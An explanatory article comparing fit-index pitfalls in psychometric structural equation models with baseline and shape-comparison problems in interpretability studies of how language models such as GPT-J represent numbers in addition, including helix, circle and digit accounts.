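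The model fits each set of five questions perfectly, so the misfit comes only from the missing link between the sets. In the population it is

F₀ = −ln(1 − 0.5²H²), where H = s/(1 + s) and s = 5λ²/(1 − λ²)

H measures how well the five questions together determine their factor. It is 0.49 for loadings of 0.4 and 0.96 for loadings of 0.9. The resulting population values of the indices are:

| Loading of every question | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
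|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.042 (passes) | 0.054 (passes) | 0.869 (fails) |
| 0.7 | 0.073 (fails) | 0.165 (fails) | 0.945 (fails) |
| 0.9 | 0.086 (fails) | 0.273 (fails) | 0.976 (passes) |

The model omits the same correlation in every row. Poorer questions improve the RMSEA and the SRMR because random error hides that correlation. The CFI worsens in this example because poor questions also correlate weakly with one another, so the baseline, which assumes no correlations, is less wrong and leaves the model less to improve on.

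When the loadings are 0.4, the CFI is the only one of the three indices that the misspecified model fails. Kenny advises against using the CFI when the baseline model's RMSEA is below 0.158, because the CFI will then be too low. The baseline's RMSEA here is 0.10, so a researcher who followed this advice would be left with the two indices that the model passes.

The exact test is also less likely to reject a wrong model when the questions measure their factors poorly. With 201 people, chi-square would average about 47 for loadings of 0.4 and 87 for loadings of 0.9, and rejection at the 5 percent level requires 49.8.

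In *On Congruence and Incongruence of Measures of Fit in Structural Equation Modeling*, Moshagen and Auerswald (2018) object that the paradox holds only for a particular definition and type of model error. In the example, the error is the missing factor correlation of 0.5, which is the same in every row. If we instead define error as the gap between the observed and predicted correlations, the model is less wrong when the loadings are low. This definition removes much of the paradox, but a psychologist who wants to know whether anxiety and depression are related cares about the correlation between the factors.

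### Cutoffs simulated for one model

McNeish and Wolf proposed in 2021 that researchers repeat Hu and Bentler's exercise for each new model, a method they call dynamic fit index cutoffs. Goretzko and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The researcher enters the model, its estimated loadings and the sample size.
2. The program adds a path that the model leaves out, such as a cross-loading, and simulates many data sets from this altered version.
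3. It fits the researcher's model, which is now wrong, to each data set and records the indices.
4. It simulates more data sets from the original model and fits that model, which is now right.
5. It looks for a cutoff that would accept at most 5 percent of the wrong fits and at least 95 percent of the right ones.

Sometimes there is no such cutoff. One example uses the anxiety and depression model with 201 people, where the alteration is the factor correlation of 0.5. With loadings of 0.9, any RMSEA cutoff between about 0.05 and 0.06 meets both conditions. With loadings of 0.4, the two sets of results overlap so much that a cutoff that rejects 95 percent of the wrong fits would also reject most of the right ones. Goretzko and colleagues note that this is especially likely with unreliable questions and small samples. The researcher at least learns that these data cannot support a decision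 about the model, which a fixed cutoff would have hidden.

Another method, ezCutoffs, simulates data only from the researcher's own model, so it always gives a cutoff but doesn't control how often a wrong model passes. Groskurth and colleagues first check which fit indices can distinguish the right model from the wrong one, and set cutoffs only for those.

Goretzko and colleagues applied tailored cutoffs to published work and concluded that the fit of many models deserved skepticism. They particularly criticized the assumption, built into 91.3 percent of the 1,011 models, that each question measures only one factor. But they could compute dynamic cutoffs for only 34 of the 221 studies, because the method requires standardized loadings and a particular type of estimation, and those 34 may not be typical of the rest.

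Tailored cutoffs correct for the loadings, the sample size and the number of questions. They still depend on the path the program adds and its strength, and a cutoff that detects a missing cross-loading may miss an error that nobody simulated. If the altered version is equivalent to the original, the results from steps 3 and 4 will differ only by chance, so no cutoff can separate them. Some forms of model also fit almost any data well, which gives them an advantage unrelated to whether they are true.

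### Baselines in neural networks

Kenny describes indices such as the CFI as placing a model on a scale from the worst possible model to the best. Recovery in activation patching is a scale of the same kind, as the two formulas show:

CFI = (baseline misfit − model misfit) / (baseline misfit − 0)

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For the survey model, the CFI is (1,000 − 50)/(1,000 − 0), or 0.95. If weaker correlations among the questions had lowered the baseline's excess to 500, the same model excess of 50 would have given a CFI of 0.90. With a baseline excess of 2,000, the CFI would have been 0.975.

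Recovery depends on the corrupted prompt in the same way. In the weekday example, the patch raised the logit difference from −4 to 2, compared with 4 on the clean prompt, so it recovered 75 percent. If the corrupted prompt had asked for two days from Tuesday instead of Friday, the right answer would have been Thursday, and the logit difference between Wednesday and Sunday might have been about 0. A patch that again raised it to 2 would have recovered 50 percent. With a different corruption that gave a starting value of −12, the same final value would have meant 87.5 percent recovery. The patched network favors Wednesday over Sunday by the same amount in all three cases.

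The patched value may also change with the prompt, because the patch leaves part of the corrupted run in place. Reporting the three raw values next to the percentage lets readers see which ones changed.

Probe scores also have a baseline. R-squared compares a probe with always guessing the average, which is a very low standard when the probe reads a vector with thousands of entries. In the geography test in *Dead Salmons*, R-squared was about 0.45 for the token embeddings and 0.38 after randomized layers. With the randomized network as the baseline, 0.45 becomes (0.45 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or 0.11.

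The CFI partly adjusts for the number of free parameters by subtracting the degrees of freedom, but recovery has no such adjustment. Replacing every activation in a layer with its value from the clean run recovers exactly 100 percent, because everything after that layer then receives the same input as in the clean run. Like the perfect fit of a model with no degrees of freedom, this score doesn't favor any shape. The same is true of a swap in a large enough subspace, so a recovery figure means little unless the researcher also reports how much of the activation the patch replaced.

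Even if the field agreed on a baseline, a patch size and a cutoff of 80 percent, a geometry that passed could still be wrong, because rivals can pass too. A linear probe can fit the days of the week to a circle in any order with an R-squared of 1, so no cutoff can exclude the wrong orders. In modular addition, the Clock formula would score about 80 percent even on a network that followed the Pizza algorithm exactly.

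A stricter cutoff would exclude the Clock in that case, but it could also reject a correct geometry in a noisy layer. No cutoff can separate rivals with the same score, such as the ring and the seven discrete states, which fit the seven daily averages equally well.

A score is more informative when the rival accounts predict different values for it, as they did for Engels and colleagues' circular patch. Researchers can work out such predictions by adapting McNeish and Wolf's procedure. They would generate artificial activations from each rival shape, add realistic noise, and run the same probe or patch on both sets. If the scores for the two shapes overlap, the experiment cannot distinguish the shapes, and the researchers need a different experiment.

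## Numbers in addition problems: helix, circle, polynomial

A patching score for one shape is hard to interpret without the scores of its rivals. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) represent the whole numbers from 0 to 99 in problems such as "23+45=". They ran the same patching test on a helix, a circle, a polynomial and a set of principal components. They report mostly on GPT-J, which solved 80.5 percent of the problems.

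### Fitting a helix to a hundred numbers

After GPT-J's first layer, the largest principal component rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark also ran a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the activations repeat at each possible period as the number rises. It had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A component with period 10 depends only on the last digit, and one with period 2 only on whether the number is odd or even. To combine the trend with the cycles, they proposed a "generalized helix":

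h(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a matrix with one column for each function in B, and linear regression finds its entries. This helix has four circles that share an axis, where an ordinary helix has one circle. The fit includes period 100 partly because it was strong in the spectrum and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

B(a) contains nine functions, but sin(πa) is zero for every whole number, so only eight of them contribute.

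Before the regression, the activations were reduced to 100 principal components. This loses nothing because GPT-J processes text from left to right, so its activation at the first number doesn't depend on the second, and there are only 100 different activations. The regression then fits 100 values in each coordinate with eight functions. This fit could fail much more easily than the weekday projection, which had thousands of adjustable weights for seven days. If the 100 numbers were in random order, the eight functions would capture only about 8 percent of the variance on average.

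### Four fits and one patching test

For the test, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the fitted point for a, and measured how far the logit of the answer a + b rose. They averaged over 100 pairs of problems. For comparison, they also patched in the actual activation, its first nine principal components, a circular fit (the helix without the linear function) and a polynomial of degree nine. These are the results at the best layer for each:

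| What they patched in | Functions or components | Rise in the answer's logit | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | All 4,096 entries | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 9 (8 nonzero) | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circle | 8 (7 nonzero) | 6.83 | 82% |
| Principal components | 9 | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial | 9 | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix beat the polynomial by 4.12. A polynomial of degree nine can turn at most eight times, while a wave with period 10 turns about 20 times between 0 and 99, so the polynomial cannot track the last digit. The gap is strong evidence that GPT-J adds using information that repeats at short intervals, but much weaker evidence for a helix, because any arrangement that separated the last digits would have the same advantage.

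More surprisingly, the helix restores the answer better than the first nine principal components do, even though it reproduces the activations less accurately. By construction, those components reproduce them with the smallest squared error that any nine dimensions allow. A researcher who chose between the two by closeness of fit would have picked the wrong one for predicting GPT-J's behavior.

The helix outperformed the circle by only 0.38, and Kantamneni and Tegmark give no standard errors. With 100 pairs, that difference is at least twice its standard error only if its standard deviation across pairs is no more than 1.9. The gap between the helix and the polynomial would meet the same threshold even with a standard deviation of 20. Picking the best layer separately for each fit makes the 0.38 difference somewhat more uncertain.

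The helix and the circle are also hard to separate because their functions overlap. Over the numbers from 0 to 99, the circle's periodic functions reproduce 62 percent of the variance of the helix's straight line, mostly through the sine with period 100. Most of the error is near the two ends, because 0 and 99 are neighbors on the circle but far apart on the line. Patching between numbers near 0 and numbers near 99 would therefore distinguish the helix from the circle better than averaging over all pairs.

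### Checks on the helix, and tasks where it does worse

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran several checks on the fit:

- They fitted the helix to 80 percent of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20 percent. It still did better than the principal components, so its success doesn't come from memorizing individual numbers.
- They shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting. The resulting helix had no meaningful effect on the answer, so the formula is not flexible enough to work with any order.
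- They removed the helix's dimensions from the activation. This harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

Removing those dimensions shows that addition depends on them, but any other curve in the same dimensions would have passed this test too. The patching results are better evidence about shape because they depend on where the fitted points lie.

The paper also reports results for five other tasks on GPT-J. The helix did better than the principal components at subtracting 23 (7.05 against 6.16) and at telling odd from even (1.11 against 1.00). The principal components did better at dividing by 5 and rounding down (5.24 against 4.55), multiplying by 1.5 (6.65 against 5.16) and solving x − a = 0 (4.77 against 4.56). The polynomial got the same score as the helix on the division task.

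All of these prompts except x − a = 0 have the same text before the number as the addition prompt, so GPT-J's activation at the number is also the same and only the later processing differs. The activation therefore contains information about the number that the helix misses, and GPT-J uses more of this information for division and multiplication than for addition. The helix is better understood as a description of the information GPT-J uses for addition than as the complete shape of the number's representation.

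The helix scored higher than the circle on four of the five other tasks, by 0.22 to 0.53, but three of those four used the same activations as addition, so those three results are not independent confirmation of the helix's advantage.

A number's position in activation space can change when the text before it changes. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared representations of the numbers 1 to 9 across tasks such as counting, comparing and adding. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics, most pairs of tasks used largely separate subspaces, but linear maps could align many of them closely. The direction for parity (odd or even) was almost perpendicular to the direction for size, at 88.8 degrees, so a model can have a number line and still represent parity separately.

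### The same curve in other coordinates

The helix's formula makes its line and circles look like separate parts, but the fit doesn't determine the parts. For any invertible matrix M,

C·B(a) = (CM⁻¹)(M·B(a))

The right-hand side uses different functions and different columns but gives the same point for every number. For example, we can replace the linear function a with a + 20·sin(2πa/100), so that the axis wobbles, and subtract 20 times the linear column from the column for that sine. The two changes cancel, so a patch inserts the same activation either way, and patching scores cannot distinguish the straight axis from the wobbling one. Psychologists have the same freedom when they rotate factors.

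The regression can also stretch the circles into ellipses and tilt the axis. A score of 7.21 therefore supports the set of functions but does not show whether the circles are round. Kantamneni and Tegmark did find that most columns of C were at right angles to one another. The main exception was the pair of columns for the line and the period-100 sine, two functions that overlap.

A less obvious change of coordinates turns most of the helix into decimal digits. Write a two-digit number as a = 10t + u, where t is the tens digit and u the units digit. The functions with periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on u, and the linear function is simply 10t + u. On the circle with period 100, the angle is

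36° × (t + u/10)

This works like the hour hand of a clock, which moves gradually from one hour to the next. If the network's hand instead jumped 36 degrees whenever the tens digit changed and stayed still in between, a smooth circle would still fit it with an R-squared of 0.97.

A table with a separate entry for every units digit and every tens digit could reproduce nearly everything in the helix. The table needs 18 functions and the helix needs eight, which is a reason to prefer the helix. But Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test such a table, so their patching results don't rule it out.

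The two accounts predict different angles between some numbers. On the smooth circle, 39 and 40 are 3.6 degrees apart and 30 and 39 are 32.4 degrees apart. With the jumping hand, 39 and 40 are 36 degrees apart and 30 and 39 coincide. One of Kantamneni and Tegmark's plots is slight evidence for the smooth circle. They fitted a helix with period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, then plotted the rest, and 93 landed between 89 and 95. A jumping hand would have put 93 on top of 95.

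### Digits, lines and rules of thumb

Other accounts seem to compete with the helix. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models represent each decimal digit on a separate circle. They trained circular probes on 1,800 numbers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested them on 200 others. The probes got every digit right for 91 and 92 percent of the numbers. In most other bases, accuracy was at most about 20 percent, and probes that used a single circle for the whole number were right less than 1 percent of the time.

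To change a digit, Levy and Geva flipped the signs of both coordinates on its circle, which should add 5 to the digit modulo 10, so that 375 becomes 325. They then had Llama 3 8B add 0 to the number. The output was exactly right in only 10 to 15 percent of cases and close in about half. When they intervened along a straight line to produce a specific number, the output was exactly right less than 1 percent of the time. They accept that the model may also represent the same number in ways other than by its digits.

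The helix may explain the near misses in the units digit. Adding 5 switches a number between odd and even, so the component with period 2 should change too, but reversing the circle with period 10 may leave it unchanged. Reversing both at once would test this. For two-digit numbers, the digit circles and the helix are closely related. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves describe decimal digits as a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on.

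The models' errors don't distinguish between the two accounts either. When Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers, most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, which suggests a wrong digit. But GPT-J made similar errors on Kantamneni and Tegmark's problems. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent were 10 too low and 27.9 percent were 10 too high, as one would expect if the circle with period 10 were correct and the rest of the helix were slightly off.

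The errors do count against a plain number line, on which an answer should usually miss by a small amount. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) argues for a line. Its linear probes predicted the logarithm of a number from activations in LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, with very high correlations. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because the numbers had between 2 and 10 digits. If the numbers of each length are evenly spread, a probe that detected only the length would reach an R-squared of 0.99. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions did depend mainly on length. They followed the actual values much more closely in the middle layers, but no layer's probe came within 1 percent of the right value even half the time.

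Zhu and colleagues also pushed activations along the probe's direction, which increased Mistral's answer in 73 percent of cases. The helix also has a linear part, so it could explain this result too. Another of their experiments supports the view that the model represents each digit separately. In the problem 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activation at the digit 5 with the activation from a run on 9999. Mistral answered 10,912, which is 9678 + 1234, so the replacement changed only that digit. Mistral's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, which may make such a result more likely.

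A line is also too imprecise to be all that GPT-J uses for addition, though it can be part of the representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a line in GPT-J that fit the numbers with an R-squared of 0.997, which still leaves a typical error of about 1.6 for the numbers from 0 to 99. When they added pairs of numbers along the line and took the closest result, fewer than 20 percent of the sums up to 100 were right, compared with more than 80 percent for GPT-J itself.

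Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe individual neurons instead of a shape. They argue that models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each raise the score of plausible answers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, responds to subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180. About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers were enough for most of the model's arithmetic, and the researchers could assign 91 percent of these neurons to a rule. Accuracy started at 95 percent. When the researchers turned off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points on the problems that rule covered, more than it fell on other problems.

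These neurons could be reading a helix. A neuron that responds to even numbers needs the component with period 2, and one that responds to a range of answers needs the linear component or the circle with period 100. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. The knockout experiment cannot settle whether the neurons read a helix, because removing a neuron that does would also do the most damage on the problems that activate it.

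The main dispute is over how the network adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark believe it combines the two numbers' helices using the Clock method, which is known from modular addition. Their main evidence is that a helix for a + b fits GPT-J's activations at the last token well, in some layers better than 27 principal components. But a network that found the sum with many separate rules could also store its answer on a helix. The Clock method requires multiplication, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step in the network.

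*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes another shape, found at a later stage of the computation. The researchers had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and examined the last layer as the model wrote each digit of the answer. The activations formed a cluster for each digit, with subgroups for the carry from the columns to the right. For example, in 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the hundreds column receives 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. When the model made errors, its activations were mostly between clusters, and the researchers attribute these errors to noise that pushes the unrounded carry past a whole number. This account is compatible with a helix at the input because it concerns a different layer and token.

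### Periodic peaks without readable digits

The Fourier peaks that led Kantamneni and Tegmark to the helix are weak evidence for it on their own. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of text and examined the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. The embeddings from every network had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. So did a list of how often each number appears in the text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

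Next, they trained linear probes to read each number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from its embedding. The transformer's probes reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.96 (1 is perfect) for odd versus even and 0.85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger signal at period 10 than the transformer, but its probes did no better than chance. They also replaced every number in the training text with a random one, while preserving how often each number appeared overall. A transformer trained on this text had nearly the same peaks, but its probes fell to chance.

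A peak can be this misleading because it averages over a thousand numbers, while a probe classifies them one at a time. Suppose each number is represented by a single value, 0.1 for even numbers and −0.1 for odd ones, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 numbers, the power at period 2 would be about 11 times the power at a typical other period. Yet guessing "even" for every positive value would be right only 54 percent of the time.

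Fu and colleagues also proved a theorem about N embeddings divided into T groups by remainder. The total power at period T and its harmonics, Φ, is N times the variance of the group averages. The theorem has two parts:

1. If Φ is zero, no linear probe can find the remainder better than chance.
2. However large Φ is, there are embeddings from which no linear probe can find the remainder more than slightly better than chance.

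The number line proves the second part. If each number from 0 to 999 sits at its own value, numbers that end in 9 average 9 more than numbers that end in 0, so there is power at period 10, and stretching the line increases that power without limit. But the last digits cycle from 0 to 9, and a linear probe for ten groups can cut the line into at most ten pieces. Each last digit appears almost equally often within a piece, so the probe's accuracy is at most 10.9 percent.

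The theorem is about the amount of power, not the height of a peak, and the number line's spectrum has no peak at period 10, so the noise example and the LSTM better illustrate a misleading peak. The theorem's first part is also slightly too strong. If the even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2 and the odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2, both groups average zero, but classifying negative values as even and positive values as odd is correct for four of the six numbers. The first part does hold for logistic regression, the kind of linear probe that Fu and colleagues mainly used, because its best fit does not depend on the embeddings when all the group averages are equal.

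None of this undermines Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching results, since a peak the network couldn't use would not have restored the answer. Fu and colleagues also found that probes for remainders worked almost perfectly on large pretrained models. But similar peaks in several models are no reason to think the models add the same way. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, those that had to split long numbers into several tokens developed remainders that probes could read. With numbers that fit in one token, the peaks varied with the training method and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance.

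### A ribbon in place of the helix

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) compared named shapes in the same three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had used. It examined activations at the equals sign and covered multiplication as well as addition. The candidates included a line, a circle, a helix, a torus (two circles with different periods) and a "ribbon", which is a helix whose radius changes with the value. A cubic polynomial was the baseline.

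They scored each shape by its Bayesian evidence, the probability of the activations averaged over all the ways of placing the shape in the space. The average penalizes a shape for having more flexibility than it needs to fit the data. They made 1,457 comparisons, each for one combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing. The ribbon had the highest evidence in 1,208 of them, the torus in 230, the cubic in 13, the circle in 4 and the helix in 2.

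The helix that lost heavily in this comparison had only one period. The comparison did not include Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, which has four periods and contains the torus as a special case when, for instance, the torus has periods 5 and 10. The ribbon contains the single-period helix and adds two functions, the value times a cosine and the value times a sine. The ribbon's wins therefore show that one circle and a straight axis are too simple, which Kantamneni and Tegmark had already assumed.

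The winning margins are also a poor guide to how different the shapes are. Each margin adds up the evidence over every problem and every coordinate, and GPT-J alone contributed 8,415 addition problems. A slight but consistent improvement can therefore produce an enormous margin, just as a chi-square test on a large survey can reject a nearly correct model.

Kumar and colleagues then tested whether each shape belonged to the concept they had probed. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape found for the last digit might really be a shape for that product. They removed the directions of related concepts and refitted the shape. If its advantage over the cubic grew, they called the shape "owned". Otherwise, they called it "inherited". They classified 81 percent of the 1,330 shapes as inherited.

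By Kumar and colleagues' criterion, 42 percent of the inherited shapes affected the network's output, as did 41 percent of the owned ones. They point out that the removal can also delete directions that belong to the concept itself, so some shapes may be wrongly counted as inherited. Only 46 of the 1,330 passed all four of their tests, which covered whether a probe could find the concept, whether a named shape fit it, whether the concept owned the shape and whether the shape affected the output.

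Removing the dimensions a shape occupied (at most five) lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points, compared with 12.6 points for removing everything the probe had found (typically nine dimensions). The shapes therefore accounted for 61 percent of the probe's effect overall, but only 32 percent in Llama's addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix for the sum also worked less well in Llama than in the other two models, and they suspect that Llama adds partly by some other method.

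## Bifactor models and the advantage of flexible models

The ribbon that won most of Kumar and colleagues' comparisons contains the single-period helix as a special case, so it could not have fit worse than the helix without a penalty for flexibility. Psychologists have argued since at least 2013 about the bifactor model, which has the same advantage. It wins almost every comparison of fit in research on mental illness, and its critics suspect that it would often win even if it were wrong.

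### Three models of a general factor

People with one psychiatric disorder are more likely than others to have a second. Suppose a survey records 11 disorders in three groups: distress (such as depression), fear (such as phobias) and externalizing (such as drug dependence). Researchers have mainly compared these models:

- Correlated factors: each disorder loads on the factor for its group, and the three factors correlate.
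- Higher-order: a general factor influences the three group factors, which influence the disorders.
- Bifactor: each disorder loads directly on a general factor and also on a specific factor for its group. All the factors are usually uncorrelated.

With three groups, the first two models are equivalent. If the group factors load 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on the general factor, they correlate with one another at 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Working backward from those correlations recovers the same three loadings.

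The bifactor model is less restricted than the higher-order model, in which the general factor affects a disorder only through its group factor. Suppose distress loads 0.9 on the general factor and depression loads 0.8 on distress. Depression's loading on the general factor is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and its loading on the part of distress that the general factor doesn't explain is 0.8 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.35. For a disorder that loads 0.6 on distress, the two loadings are 0.54 and 0.26. Their ratio is about 2 to 1 for every disorder in the group. *Modeling General and Specific Abilities* notes that the bifactor model doesn't have this constraint. For the 11 disorders, dropping it raises the number of free parameters from 25 to 33.

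### Data from a different model

In *The limitations of model fit in comparing the bi-factor versus higher-order models*, Murray and Johnson (2013) suspected that the bifactor model's good record in intelligence research came partly from this extra freedom. They simulated three data sets of 500 people each, structured like a battery of 21 cognitive tests. One followed the higher-order model exactly. The others added small complications, such as cross-loadings of 0.2 and correlations of 0.1 between two tests' residuals (the parts of the scores that the factors don't explain). When the fitted models left these complications out, the fit indices often shifted in the bifactor model's favor.

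Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2019), in *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?*, ran a much larger test for psychiatric data. They first found 56 studies that had compared correlated factors with a bifactor model, and the bifactor model had won in 95 percent of them. Then they simulated data from a correlated-factors model of 11 disorders, using estimates from an influential 2012 study. In most conditions they added one complication with a strength of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5:

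- a cross-loading of one fear disorder on distress
- a correlation between the residuals of two disorders from different groups
- a correlation between the residuals of two disorders from the same group

The samples ranged from 500 to 40,000 people, and the data were either yes-or-no diagnoses or symptom counts. This made 180 conditions, with 500 samples in each. Greene and colleagues fitted both models to every sample, without including the complication in either model.

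For symptom counts with a cross-loading, the RMSEA, CFI, TLI (an index similar to the CFI) and SRMR never favored the correlated-factors model. About two thirds of the comparisons favored the bifactor model, and the rest were ties. Greene and colleagues counted ties as failures, which is harsh, because two models that fit equally well to three decimal places ought to tie. The indices did better when the complication was inside one group. Then the RMSEA and TLI usually favored the correlated-factors model for symptom counts.

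The pattern makes sense given how a general factor works. If panic disorder depends on distress as well as fear, it correlates more strongly with the distress disorders than the correlated-factors model allows. The bifactor model can partly account for these stronger correlations by raising panic disorder's general loading and lowering its specific one. The same adjustment is less useful for a link between two disorders in one group, because raising their general loadings would also raise their correlations with the other groups.

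AIC and BIC are information criteria, which penalize a model for each free parameter. When the data contained a complication, AIC still favored the bifactor model in most conditions, including many with small samples. BIC has a heavier penalty and did better, but it also failed in many of the large samples when the complication was moderate or strong. These are the average leads for symptom counts with a cross-loading of 0.3:

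| Sample size | Lead on AIC | Lead on BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Bifactor, by 18.1 | Correlated factors, by 34.1 |
| 10,000 | Bifactor, by 37.2 | Correlated factors, by 20.5 |
| 20,000 | Bifactor, by 76.3 | Bifactor, by 13.1 |
| 40,000 | Bifactor, by 153.7 | Bifactor, by 84.8 |

At 40,000 people, the average RMSEA was 0.010 for the correlated-factors model and 0.007 for the bifactor model, so both fit extremely well. The large sample made this trivial difference in fit appear overwhelming by the standard researchers often use, which treats a lead of 10 as decisive.

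Without complications, the bifactor model reproduced the correlated-factors model's covariance matrix perfectly, as expected of a more general model, and BIC correctly favored correlated factors at every sample size. The problem arises when both fitted models are slightly wrong, as they probably always are for real patients.

### Fitting models to random data

*Quantifying Parsimony in Structural Equation Modeling* (Preacher, 2006) defines fit propensity as a model's average ability to fit diverse patterns of data. To measure it, a researcher draws thousands of random correlation matrices, fits the competing models to all of them and compares how well they fit. A model that fits random data well would probably have fit the real data well even if its theory were false.

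The number of parameters only partly explains a model's flexibility. Preacher compared two five-parameter models of the same three variables. In one, two unrelated causes affect the third variable (X → Y ← Z), and in the other, the variables form a chain (X → Y → Z). Over 10,000 random matrices, the chain fit better on average, with a mean SRMR of 0.082 compared with 0.246 for the first model.

The reason lies in which correlations are possible. Once the correlations of X with Y and of Y with Z are known, the correlation of X with Z must lie in the range

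r_XY · r_YZ ± √[(1 − r_XY²)(1 − r_YZ²)]

In the sleep, mood and exercise survey, two of the correlations are 0.6 and 0.5, so the third can lie anywhere from −0.39 to 0.99. The chain predicts 0.30, the exact middle of that range. The model with two unrelated causes predicts 0, which is off-center. Preacher drew only positive correlations, so 0 was at the very edge of the range in those draws.

A model with more parameters can fit random data worse than one with fewer. Preacher compared a 12-parameter model with a 9-parameter one, and the 9-parameter model fit much better. The larger model had two uncorrelated factors with three tests each, so it required all nine correlations between the two sets of tests to be exactly zero.

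Preacher also took five models of well-being from a published study and fitted them to random data. They ranked in almost the same order as on the real data, and the only two that switched places were nearly tied on the random data. The published ranking was therefore evidence of little beyond how flexible the models were.

Falk and Muthukrishna (2020), in *Parsimony in Model Selection*, released software for this procedure and showed that which model is more flexible can depend on what counts as random data. They compared a one-factor model with a chain of six variables. The factor model was more flexible when all correlations were positive, but less flexible when negative ones were allowed. One reason is that the factor model forced two of the loadings to be equal, so it fits poorly when those two variables correlate with the others in opposite directions.

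They also examined a ten-question self-esteem scale, which a single factor fits poorly. Researchers have tried adding specific factors for positively and negatively worded questions, or letting the residuals of similarly worded questions correlate. On random data, the CFI increased with the number of parameters, even though it adjusts for degrees of freedom. It averaged about 0.79 for the 39-parameter model with correlated residuals. A bifactor model with 31 parameters had the best RMSEA and TLI on random data. But on real answers from 1,127 people, the model with correlated residuals had the best RMSEA and TLI, so flexibility alone doesn't explain why it beat the bifactor models on those indices.

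Bonifay and Cai (2017), in *On the complexity of item response theory models*, applied the procedure to models of answers to individual questions, using 1,000 random data sets. Four of the models had 20 parameters and the fifth, a one-factor model, had 21, according to Suh, Bonifay and Cai (2025) in *Random Item Response Data Generation Using a Limited-Information Approach*. The bifactor model and an exploratory factor model, which lets the data determine the loadings, fit the random data best. The one-factor model fit worst despite its extra parameter.

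### The defense of the bifactor model

Bader and Moshagen (2022), in *No Probifactor Model Fit Index Bias*, argue that the indices in Greene and colleagues' simulation worked as intended. Neither fitted model included the complication, so both were wrong, and the indices favored the one whose predictions were closer to the data. *On the Distortion of Model Fit* discusses an earlier simulation in intelligence research and makes the related point that this kind of distortion is to be expected in general, not just with bifactor models.

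This defense is right on the narrow question of what the indices measure. But researchers have used the bifactor model's better scores on them to argue that there is a general factor of mental illness, often called "p". In Greene and colleagues' data, the bifactor model scored better even though there was no separate general factor with direct effects on the disorders.

In their reply, *Model Fit Is a Fallible Indicator of Model Quality*, Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2022) accept that the indices can be mathematically correct and say the bias is in how researchers interpret them. They cite an analysis by Watts and colleagues that removed one of 15 psychiatric measures at a time from the general factor. Removing one measure should hardly change a truly general factor, but correlations between the resulting general factors ranged from about −0.9 to 0.9. This is better evidence against p, at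 least in those data, than any fit index, because it tests something the theory requires.

The same researchers also disagree about whether the bifactor model is more flexible than its number of parameters implies. In *Assessing the fitting propensity of factor models* (2025), Bader and Moshagen fitted common factor models to three million random matrices. They concluded that the number of parameters explained most of the differences in fit, so the RMSEA and TLI allow a fair comparison. In *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues object that those models had different numbers of parameters, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their form.

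Bonifay and colleagues instead compared models with equal numbers of parameters on 10,000 random matrices of 16 variables. Among bifactor models with 48 parameters, 41.7 percent of the matrices met their threshold with three specific factors, 35.0 percent with four and 29.6 percent with five. When there are fewer specific factors, the groups are larger, so the specific factors can account for more pairs of variables. Three factors can account for 35 of the 120 pairs, but five can account for only 18.

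This shows that a model's form matters, but not that bifactor models have an unfair advantage over correlated-factors models. Bonifay and colleagues compared a correlated-factors model with a bifactor variant, each with 42 parameters, and the two met the threshold about equally often (23.4 and 25.5 percent). The variant isn't the standard bifactor model, because it has no specific factor for one group and lets the other specific factors correlate. Still, the result is closer to Bader and Moshagen's position than to their critics'.

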